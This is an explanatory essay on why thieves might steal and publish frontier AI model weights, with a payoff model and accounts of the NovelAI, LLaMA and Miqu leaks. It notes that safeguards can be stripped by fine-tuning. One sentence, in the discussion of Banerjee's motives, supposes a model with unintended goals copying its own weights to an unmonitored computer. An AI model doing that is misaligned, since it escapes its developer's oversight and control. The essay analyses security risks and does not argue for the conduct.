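# Why thieves might publish stolen AI models

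## What can a thief do with a stolen AI model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Stealing a model means copying its weights without permission. The developer keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft for months.

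A thief with a stolen model can keep its weights secret and use them, sell them, demand a ransom for them, or publish them online for anyone to download. Publishing gives away something the thief worked and took risks to get, but for some thieves it can still be the best option. A state may want to reduce a rival company's lead, a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) may object to secret models on principle, and an extortionist may need to carry out a threat. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, so the case for expecting thieves to publish one rests on economic reasoning and smaller incidents.

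### Weights, access, code and outputs

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service that the developer controls, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. The difference matters most for safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that once people run a model on their own machines, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, except that the developer never agreed to it.

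In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, said that a model's weights hold the results of a great deal of spending in one set of files. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, before staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief still needs some skill in machine learning and may have to work out details of the model's architecture, but Nevo thought these obstacles were small compared with the cost of training. He added that the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and that the thief can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, a cheap further round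 of training.

Nevo's figure of half a cent is the cost of answering one user. A state that wants to run thousands of copies of a model as research assistants, or a company that wants to serve millions of customers, needs data centres full of specialised chips, and few thieves have those. The same stolen model can therefore be worth much more to a thief who has them than to one who doesn't.

Headlines often confuse stolen access to a model with stolen weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release and offered to about 40 companies. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune's summary of a Bloomberg report, a handful of people in a private Discord group got into the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group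 guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. They kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Despite the headline's "leaked", the article describes people using the model where it already ran, and nothing in it suggests that anyone copied the weights. Whoever controls the servers can end this kind of unauthorised access by closing the route in.

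Criminals trade in stolen access to AI models on a large scale, a practice called LLMjacking. They steal the digital keys that a company uses to call the models and run up usage on its account. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a resale service, Jet Night, found by Google researchers. It sold supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs. The service also announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

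Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't disable the copy by canceling keys or changing passwords. Stolen access to a hosted model can be cut off that way, but it needs no hardware and gives the thief whatever model the victim currently pays for. An ordinary criminal who wants a strong model for fraud can rent one for the price of a restaurant meal, which limits what other criminals would pay for the weights.

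People also take source code and outputs from AI companies. Thieves have stolen source code from the French developer Mistral AI, among others. The code can show how a company trains and runs its models, but a thief who has only the code still needs data and computing power to train a model. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights. When OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation in 2026, it said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Distillation produces an imitation and requires further training, whereas a thief who steals the weights has the original model.

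### What each choice is worth

Dave Banerjee, who writes on AI security, listed the motives for theft in a short post, *Why Steal Model Weights?* He says he dictated it in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, and it contains no data. It is useful because he found many of the obvious motives weak.

Consider hoarding, which means keeping the weights secret for the thief's own use. Its worth depends on exclusive value, what the weights are worth to the thief as long as few others have them. Banerjee doubted that a thief could make money by serving the model to the public. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI on price, and if the stolen model were one that OpenAI had held back, OpenAI could release its best model and win the customers anyway. He also doubted that the weights alone teach a rival much about how to build the next model. They reveal the architecture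 and little else, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could question the model about them. (Anyone able to take the weights, he noted, has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too.)

Banerjee took misuse and speed more seriously as motives. A thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief can also use a stolen, unreleased model for AI research. Banerjee imagined a future model, "GPT-8", that makes research inside OpenAI five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own laboratories by the same factor if it had the computing power to run the model. His list also includes theft by the model itself, in which a model with goals its developer did not intend copies its own weights to a computer nobody monitors.

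Banerjee guessed that another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but he also gave reasons to doubt that figure. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months, a buyer gains little over a free download. The buyer would also have the same poor prospects as the thief of making money from the model or learning from it. Banerjee assumed that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, would bid. The seller also keeps a copy, and no buyer can check that the seller hasn't sold the weights to someone else or won't publish them later, so a careful buyer would pay less than what exclusive access would be worth.

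A thief could also try data extortion, demanding a ransom in return for not publishing the model, but a victim who pays gets only a promise. The thief's expected gain is the sum demanded multiplied by the chance that the victim pays, reduced by the risk of being arrested while negotiating.

The remaining option is to publish the model. Banerjee thought that hacktivists devoted to open-source software might do this for ideological reasons. In a footnote he called this very unlikely, because they would first have to break into a frontier laboratory, and he expected them to manage that only if attack became far easier than defence. He thought that states would probably not publish, since a country would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. He argued that the developer could easily recognise its own model by training it to react in a peculiar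 way to a secret passphrase, then typing the passphrase into the published copy.

That test would identify the model's developer but not the thief. A state faces diplomatic consequences only if somebody can also trace the theft to it, or if other governments believe the accusation without proof. Banerjee's argument is therefore strong for a state that expects exposure and much weaker for one that expects to hide behind an invented group of activists. Publishing the model, unlike hoarding it, also alerts the developer to the theft, and the developer then closes the way in.

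### A comparison of the four

A thief who weighs these choices is in effect comparing four prices. Publishing wins when

*w × L + g − c  >  the largest of E, S and R*

*L* is the victim's loss from publication, in money, and *w* is the weight the thief puts on that loss. *w* is zero if the thief is indifferent to the victim and one if the thief values a dollar of the victim's loss as much as a dollar of personal gain. The direct gain *g* is whatever else the thief gets from publishing, such as fame, a political point or a reputation for carrying out threats. The term *c* is the harm to the thief from prosecution, retaliation and lost access. On the other side, *E* is what exclusive use of the weights is worth to the thief, *S* is the price a buyer would pay, and *R* is the expected ransom. *S* and *R* are the amounts left after subtracting the risks of selling and of demanding a ransom.

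The numbers below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, or in whatever the thief would give up instead of money. In this example, publication costs the developer 500 no matter who publishes the model.

| Thief | w × L | g | c | Publishing | E | S | R | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with ample computing power | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | 0 | 150 | −50 | 400 | 100 | 0 | Hoard |
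| State with little computing power | 0.4 × 500 = 200 | 0 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 100 | 0 | Publish |
| Hacktivist | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Publish |
| Criminal | 0 × 500 = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Ransom |

A state with ample computing power has much more reason to keep a stolen model to itself than to publish it. It can use the model, and publishing would give the same model to all its competitors. It would publish only if exclusive access lost most of its value and the state also became less afraid of exposure.

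The state with little computing power cannot do much with the weights, and it cares more about the rival's loss, perhaps because it has no AI industry of its own to protect. It publishes, but it would sell instead if its cost of publishing rose from 80 to above 100. Whether such a state publishes depends largely on *c*, the diplomatic cost that Banerjee thought decisive, and on whether anyone would really pay it the $100 million.

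The hacktivist's sale price, *S*, is zero even though a buyer might exist, because selling the model to a government would betray the cause behind the theft. A hacktivist with fewer scruples has an *S* of 100 and sells. The hacktivist row describes one motive, but many people who claim it have others too.

A criminal publishes a stolen model only after the profitable options have failed. The criminal gains almost nothing from harming the developer, so they first ask for money. If the developer refuses to pay, *R* drops to zero and the criminal looks for a buyer. If none appears, the criminal can either use the model, worth 0.5, or publish it, worth 1, and a small gain in reputation is now enough to make publishing the better choice.

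The formula treats the choices as exclusive, although a thief can use a model for a while, sell a copy and still publish it later. Publishing first destroys the exclusive value, the sale price and the ransom, and nobody can undo publication, so a thief has a reason to wait. The formula also leaves out disagreement inside the group that holds the weights. A state may have every reason to hoard them while one of its contractors has a reason to sell.

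### How time changes the sum

Stolen weights also lose value while the thief waits, because open-weight models catch up. How quickly this happens depends on the open-weight lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026. Once open-weight models catch up, anyone can download a model about as good as the stolen one, so the thief has nothing exclusive left to use or sell. Publishing the stolen weights would then do the developer little harm, because customers who would run the leaked model for free already have an equivalent.

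Suppose the victim's loss, the exclusive value, the sale price and the ransom all fall in a straight line to zero over the lag, while the cost of publishing and its direct gain stay fixed. For the state with little computing power, the gain from publishing starts at 200 and the sale price at 100. Both shrink in proportion, but the cost of publishing stays at 80. Publishing beats selling only while the gain exceeds the sale price by more than 80. That holds for the first fifth of the lag, which is about 24 days if the lag is four months and about six weeks if it is seven.

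The timing is reversed for a criminal who might still collect a ransom. Publishing becomes the best choice only when the expected ransom has fallen from 15 to less than 1, which happens in about the last eight days of a four-month lag. An extortionist who is seriously negotiating will tend to publish late, or as soon as the victim refuses and no buyer turns up. With these figures, the hacktivist publishes at any point, because most of the gain comes from the act itself. The timing of a real leak might therefore give a clue to who was behind it, but only a faint one, because the figures are invented.

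The straight line is a simplification. In practice, how long a stolen model stays valuable depends on the model and what it is used for. Banerjee's unreleased model would stay valuable for longer. If open-weight developers match a closed model four months after its release, a thief who takes it three months before release has seven months before they catch up. The lag also varies by task. CBS News reported that Moonshot said its open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI overall but consistently beat some frontier closed models in certain categories, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the company's claim is right, a stolen copy of one of those models had already lost its value for that kind of work by the time Kimi K3 came out, though it may still have been useful for other tasks.

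Rodriguez asked Nevo whether weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives, and Nevo said it depends on the purpose. A model's age matters in a competition between countries, though he thought a stolen one might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do "something terrible" with a model that is capable of it, he said, it makes no difference if the company has a better model a few months later. This seems right about the developer's own progress, but progress in open-weight models does matter. Once a free model can do the same terrible thing, the thief loses exclusivity and the stolen copy adds little to the danger.

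When open-weight models lag only a little behind the best closed ones, the case for anything a thief could do with a stolen model is weaker, and so is the reason to steal it. But the leading open-weight developers could stop publishing their best models. The lag would then grow, exclusive access to stolen weights would be worth more, and publishing them could do more damage.

### The public record

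Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked before, including those of Meta's LLaMA and the models known as NovelAI and Miqu, but none of these was a closed frontier model that its developer was guarding as a critical secret.

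The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that nobody is hoarding a stolen model, because a thief who hoards has every reason to keep quiet, and so may the victim. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, in which a Russian espionage group had an estimated 14 months of undetected access to organisations that included several US government departments. Even afterwards, he said, outsiders did not fully know what the group had copied. States could have stolen frontier weights already without anyone outside knowing, and some people in the field assume that they have. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune after the Mythos incident that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence beyond the weakness of the controls. A dump cannot stay secret, since its purpose is to let everyone have the file, so the absence of any known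 dump of a stolen frontier model is fairly good evidence that none has happened.

The closest thing to a weight theft since then came in October 2026, during a series of break-ins at companies that host AI applications for programmers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, published by the security firm Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine that had disclosed incidents by 30 October. Wiz raised the count to at least 14 within days, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several of the cases, the intruders sought keys to AI models. Wiz tracked one stolen key that was first tested half an hour after the theft and then used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours on the fourth day.

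One of the companies, Fireworks AI, runs models for more than 10,000 customers. It detected a break-in on 6 October and at first reported no evidence that anyone had reached models or training data. On 9 November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) both list model weights among the affected data.

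Fireworks gives programmers access to open-weight models and is not a frontier developer, so the weights were probably versions that customers had adapted for their own use. The company's word "incomplete" suggests that some were unfinished. Investigators attributed the first break-in to a well-known criminal group that works for money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the one follow-up attack that Inc. Russia described in detail, the intruder used a key and credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a coding tool whose maker is a Fireworks customer. None of these accounts mentions anyone selling the weights, demanding a ransom for them or putting them online.

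## What happened when model weights did leak?

Model weights have been published online against their owners' wishes at least three times. In October 2022, hackers published an image generator belonging to the subscription service NovelAI. In March 2023, an anonymous user posted LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing only with approved researchers. In January 2024, somebody at a customer of Mistral AI leaked a model that became known as Miqu. Only the NovelAI leak began with a break-in, and none of the leakers is known to have asked for money.

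### NovelAI's image generator

NovelAI began in June 2021 as a tool for writing stories. On 3 October 2022 its owner, the American company Anlatan, added a model that generates anime-style pictures from written descriptions. Anlatan had made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a general image model that Stability AI had released that August, on a large collection of anime pictures. Subscribers paid between $10 and $25 a month.

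Stable Diffusion had reportedly leaked too, on the anonymous message board 4chan, shortly before its planned release. Users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Stability AI was about to give the model away, so the leak only made this possible sooner.

Anlatan charged for its model. Three days after the launch, hackers attacked its server and published the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), an economics paper that used the leak as a natural experiment. The files spread by torrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with each other. Anyone with a suitable computer could then make the same pictures at home for almost nothing. The paper does not identify the hackers or mention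 any message or demand from them, so their motive remains unknown. Nieman Lab reported that the company had paused the service for emergency maintenance because of a hacking incident and a surge of visitors, mostly from Japan and South Korea.

Anlatan then tried to get individual copies taken down. Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to remove a project that linked to its "leaked proprietary software" and included some of its server code. GitHub published the notice on 30 November. The project's name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory. The company wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model once before, and it listed 23 copies of the project that other people had made. Sixteen of those had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven copies used "ImageAI", probably because the owner had renamed the project.

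By then hobbyists were building new models on the stolen one. Aituts, a hobby guide to image generation, describes the Anything series as fine-tuned versions of NovelAI's model, and says that the OrangeMix series, which was very popular in Japan, usually merged Anything V3 with NovelAI's model and others. Merging combines the weights of several models into one without new training. These accounts of how the models were made rely on what hobbyists said about their own work, and some people disputed them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, an anonymous campaigner attacked Anything V3 in a post headed *anything-v3.0 DMCA*. The post reproduced complaints that Anlatan had sent to Google on 12 November, but those complaints were about pages that shared NovelAI's own leaked files. Other users replied that Anlatan had sent no complaint about Anything V3.

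If Aituts is right about the ancestry, models derived from the stolen one reached people who may never have heard of the theft. *AnimateZero* (2023), a research paper on turning still pictures into video, used Anything V5 as one of seven test models. The paper gives a public download page as the model's source and doesn't mention NovelAI.

The best evidence of how far the original leak spread comes from China. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese users had no domestic image generator before October 2022 and could not easily use foreign ones because of government policy, language and payment restrictions. The leaked model then spread quickly through Chinese social media, along with tutorials. The economists collected data on 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a platform where customers commission drawings from artists, and compared full-body anime characters, which the model could draw, with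 wallpapers, which it could not draw well. They reported that after the leak the average price of a character drawing fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

Those figures are changes in logarithms, which the paper treats as percentages, a poor approximation for changes so large. Converted properly, the estimates give a fall in price of about 47% and rises of about 235% in orders and 76% in revenue. The paper also compares only two kinds of drawing, so anything else that changed the market for anime characters that autumn would count as an effect of the leak. The direction of the change is still plausible, and it suggests that within months the leaked copy affected a market where NovelAI could hardly sell anything. Many of the people using the copy there had never been potential customers, so the company's loss was smaller than the number of users might suggest.

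NovelAI survived the leak. The hackers had taken one early model, and the company could still make better ones. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later image model that the company built on SDXL, Stability AI's larger successor to Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the company itself published the weights of its original anime model for research and personal use. NovelAI's customer guide, *Image Generation Models*, now lists V5 as the latest model, an original design that took 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips to train.

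### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). Academics, industry laboratories, governments and civil society groups could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying these limits would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

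Meta's limits on access lasted about a week. On Thursday 2 March, Indian time, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models on 4chan's technology board, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Somebody then submitted a pull request (a proposed change that a project's owner can accept or refuse) to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. It put the torrent next to the link to Meta's application form, offering to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The magazine took this as a joke mocking the application process. A second pull request offered a torrent with a different set of weights.

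Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, helped LLaMA spread further. He described what he did in an interview with The Verge and published the transcript under his online name, shawwn (2023). The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours to download. In the partly downloaded files, he found the link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He used it to download the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and was trying LLaMA out within about half an hour.

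Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He left a party to deal with this, and 90 minutes later he had put a full copy on the hosting service Cloudflare. Sending such large files to many people usually costs a host thousands of dollars, but Cloudflare didn't charge for outgoing traffic. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

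Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also sent takedown requests. On Hugging Face, osanseviero posted a staff notice in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had described one copy as an unauthorised distribution, and invited both sides to comment in public. On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's download tool, llama-dl. GitHub removed the tool and the 402 copies that other users had made of it, because Meta claimed that all or most of the copies also broke its copyright. That removed many convenient ways to find the weights, but the torrent and any copies people had already saved did not depend on GitHub.

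Analytics India Magazine reported that the torrent from "llamanon" contained a unique identifier that Meta could use to trace leakers. Presser thought that Meta had made a separate download link for each approved applicant and needed only to look up the one in the torrent. He didn't believe the leaker was a Meta employee, and Futurism also concluded that it was most likely someone with early access. As far as is publicly known, Meta never named the person, and nobody has established a motive. The pull request may have come from somebody else, so its joke about bandwidth is weak evidence of the leaker's motive.

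Outsiders began improving LLaMA almost at once. The smallest version needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most home computers have. Within days people had it running on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and one researcher ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second. Users on 4chan wrote an installation guide. Presser found that many people thought the model was poor because Meta's sample code let it repeat itself endlessly. After correcting the settings, he judged it close to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He expected somebody to turn it into a private version of ChatGPT within two years.

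About a week after LLaMA's weights leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the models on a laptop. A few days later, on 13 March 2023, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a simpler method than the one behind ChatGPT. The leak was not responsible for all of this, since university researchers could get LLaMA by applying to Meta. It mattered more for the hobbyists who used llama.cpp, many of whom Meta would never have approved.

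Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The model did remain closed to organisations that respect licences, because a company could not lawfully build a product on the leaked weights, but it was less closed to individuals, who had guides and fast download links within days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that every widely distributed model with unknown capabilities raised the chance that somebody would find a dangerous one. In July 2023 Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

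### Mistral's Miqu

Mistral, then less than a year old, used Llama 2 to start work with its first customers, a small selected group. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later said the company had retrained a model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to all its computers. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, which the company dates to 27 September 2023.

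About four months later, someone uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face without explanation. The Decoder reported that an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. In most of the early tests by hobbyists, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, and on one benchmark it ranked second to GPT-4. Its answers resembled those of Mistral's models, and people began to guess where it came from. VentureBeat reported that some suspected Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

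Mensch replied on 31 January 2024, in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the file smaller. Rounding each of 70 billion weights from sixteen bits to four, for example, cuts a model from 140 gigabytes to 35 but lowers its quality somewhat. The leaked version also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the source. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Hobbyists converted the rounded weights back into a form suited to further training and merged them with other descendants of Llama 2, as in the popular Midnight Miqu series.

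Mensch's post is the only public account of the leaker, and he had a reason to make the incident sound harmless, since a customer had just failed to keep his company's model secret. He also had less reason to worry, because Mistral was working on a better model, Mistral Large, which it released on 26 February, less than a month later. In March 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, although he wouldn't say from what starting point. Nobody can know how fast Mistral would have grown without the leak, but the leak evidently didn't deter investors, who put more money into the company in June 2024.

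### How the three compare

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights got out | Break-in | Breach of trust, probably by an approved applicant | Breach of trust by a customer's employee |
| Stated motive | None known | None known | None known |
| Time to wide copying | Probably days; no exact count | About four days | About three days |
| Owner's response | Paused the service, sent legal notices | Shut the download link, sent legal notices | Suggested giving credit |
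| Effect of takedowns | Copies and descendants kept circulating | GitHub acted on 403 projects, but the torrent survived | Mistral requested none |
| Commercial result | Still selling newer models in 2026 | Published the next generation free | Revenue up 25-fold in a year, by its own account |

Takedown requests did not bring the weights back under control in either case where the owner sent them. Copies of the source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code also kept spreading in 2026 despite the company's requests, according to CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak*.

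Hackers broke into the company behind NovelAI, took its model and published it, and the company confirmed in legal notices that its software had leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, but they were writing about general-purpose AI, and NovelAI's model drew anime characters. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu were general-purpose language models, but the people who leaked them probably had permission to hold the files and did not need to steal them. Neither was the most capable model of its day. Miqu trailed GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked.

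These cases fit the earlier comparison of a thief's choices. Meta gave LLaMA free to anyone it approved, so no buyer would have paid much for a stolen copy. NovelAI rented out its model for $10 to $25 a month, and Miqu was an old model that several customers already had. The leakers had so little to lose by publishing that even a weak motive was enough, whether attention, mischief or a wish to share. A thief who held the best unreleased model of 2026 would give up far more by publishing it.

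The owners also had less to lose than a frontier developer would. Meta was already sending LLaMA to outsiders, and Mistral admitted to distributing its model freely. Both companies soon gave away or sold a better model. A company whose income depends on keeping its best model to itself could suffer much more from a leak, so the calm response to Miqu is a poor guide to how it would react. The three leaks also don't show how often thieves publish what they steal, since models that thieves keep to themselves stay out of sight.

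Past leaks are also weak evidence of how much harm a leaked frontier model could do. LLaMA was good enough to write spam or disinformation, and CyberScoop warned about both, but nobody had shown that it could break into well-defended systems. Hardware requirements would slow the spread of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Presser estimated that the largest LLaMA could run on a single data-centre chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent, and the smallest ran on a gaming computer. A frontier model of 2026 would probably need at least a whole server, so fewer people who downloaded it could run it at home, although a company or criminal group could still rent the machines.

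## Would a state publish a rival company's model?

A state might publish a stolen model to ruin the business of the company that made it. Meta and Mistral lost little when LLaMA and Miqu leaked, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from models that nobody else has. If a state put one of those models online, people could use it without paying the company.

No state has been publicly caught publishing a rival company's model. The closest known case involves Chinese AI companies, which the United States accuses of using American models' outputs to copy them and then releasing the copies for free. If the accusation is true, China has a cheaper way to do similar damage and little reason to publish stolen weights. A state with few chips and no AI companies of its own may have more reason to publish them, as may a state already in open conflict with the United States.

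### How free copies would hurt the developer

A closed developer pays for a model before earning anything from it, then recovers the money by charging customers more than it costs to serve them. It can do this only while nobody else offers the same thing. Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, wrote in Palladium magazine that research and training can take up more than half of a major laboratory's computing costs. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 in computing to produce, and research and training, spread over everything the developer sells, add another $1. The developer must charge $2 to cover its computing bill, while a company running a free copy of the model can charge a little over $1 and still make money.

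The developer could match that price, since it has already paid for the training, but it would then earn nothing to fund the next model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models copied by training on another model's outputs. It describes their free release as a subsidy to the world's AI users at the expense of American developers.

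Publication also weakens the developer's legal position. American law protects a trade secret only while the information is not generally known. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an order that barred a man from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, because the code had spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. The thief would still have committed a crime. The developer could also claim copyright, as Meta did with LLaMA, but courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. A bank or a large cloud company would probably avoid a stolen model while the law was unclear. Cheap competition would come from individuals, small operators and hosts in countries where American court orders have no force.

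Publishing a stolen model might hurt its developer more by discouraging investors than by reducing sales. A single leak would cost the developer only the few months of exclusive sales left before open-weight models catch up. But investors fund models that do not exist yet, expecting the developer to be able to charge for them, and a leak would show them that somebody got past the company's security. If they thought the next model could be stolen and published too, they would invest less, and the company would fall behind for lack of computing power. There is no direct evidence that one leak could do such lasting harm, because no investor has yet had to react to one.

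### Why a lagging state might want this

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar move in patent races, where several firms work towards the same invention and the first to finish gets the patent. A patent office grants a patent only for something new and not obvious from what is already public. In *Publish or Perish* (2000), Gideon Parchomovsky pointed out that a firm that expects to lose can publish its partial results so that the winner's invention no longer counts as new. Douglas Lichtman, Scott Baker and Kate Kraus added in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000) that publication can prolong the race, because the leader then has to go further beyond public knowledge to earn a patent, which gives the laggard time to catch up. Baker and Claudio Mezzetti later modelled the tactic formally in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005).

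A dump would have a similar effect. Everyone would have the leader's latest result, and the leader would need to make something better before it could charge a premium again. But unlike a firm in a patent race, which can legally give away its own work, the state would be giving away stolen property. Extra time also helps a laggard only if it can use it. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that estimated the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. If the next round depends on computing power, restarting the race favours the leader.

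In *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler reviewed research on contestants who harm a rival's performance instead of improving their own. Contestants tend to do this more when the winner gets much more than the loser, and they tend to target the strongest competitor. The AI race may look like such a contest to a government that is behind. Francis argued that the first country whose models can design their own successors might gain a permanent military advantage, and a government that believed him would have much to gain from slowing the leader down.

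The same literature also contains a reason not to publish. When there are many contestants, harming one helps all the others, so the saboteur takes on all the effort and risk but gets only part of the benefit. If a state published Anthropic's best model, Anthropic would suffer most. OpenAI and Google would also face cheaper competition, but they would have newer models of their own to sell and could win over some of Anthropic's customers. To weaken the American industry as a whole, a state would have to steal from several companies, or from one repeatedly.

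Francis came closest to describing publication as a weapon, although he was writing about models that Chinese companies train and release themselves. If China is treated as a single rational actor, he wrote, copying American models and giving the copies away could be "a brilliant tactic to kneecap a foreign industry". He compared this to a company giving away one layer of a market because it can't hope to monopolise that layer. A state without enough chips to serve a frontier model to the world is in a similar position and gives up little by publishing, which is why the earlier payoff comparison favoured publication for a state with little computing power.

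### What free models have done to closed developers so far

Lawful open releases show roughly how investors and customers react when a strong model becomes free. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value. The loss of nearly $600 billion was the largest any company had ever suffered in a day. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

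Investors soon changed their minds. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. OpenAI had no listed shares to sell in January, but at the end of March it raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double its valuation the previous October.

Publishing a stolen model would differ from this episode. Investors sold Nvidia because they had heard that a good model could be cheap to make. A stolen model would have cost its developer as much as ever, and many more people would want chips to run it. The theft would reflect badly on one company's security, so that company and its backers would probably lose the most.

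By the summer of 2026, free models were much closer to the best closed ones. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines about a dozen tests. The best closed American model scored three points more. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, processed close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, and their share had nearly tripled since January. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reported that 60% of American users' token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token.

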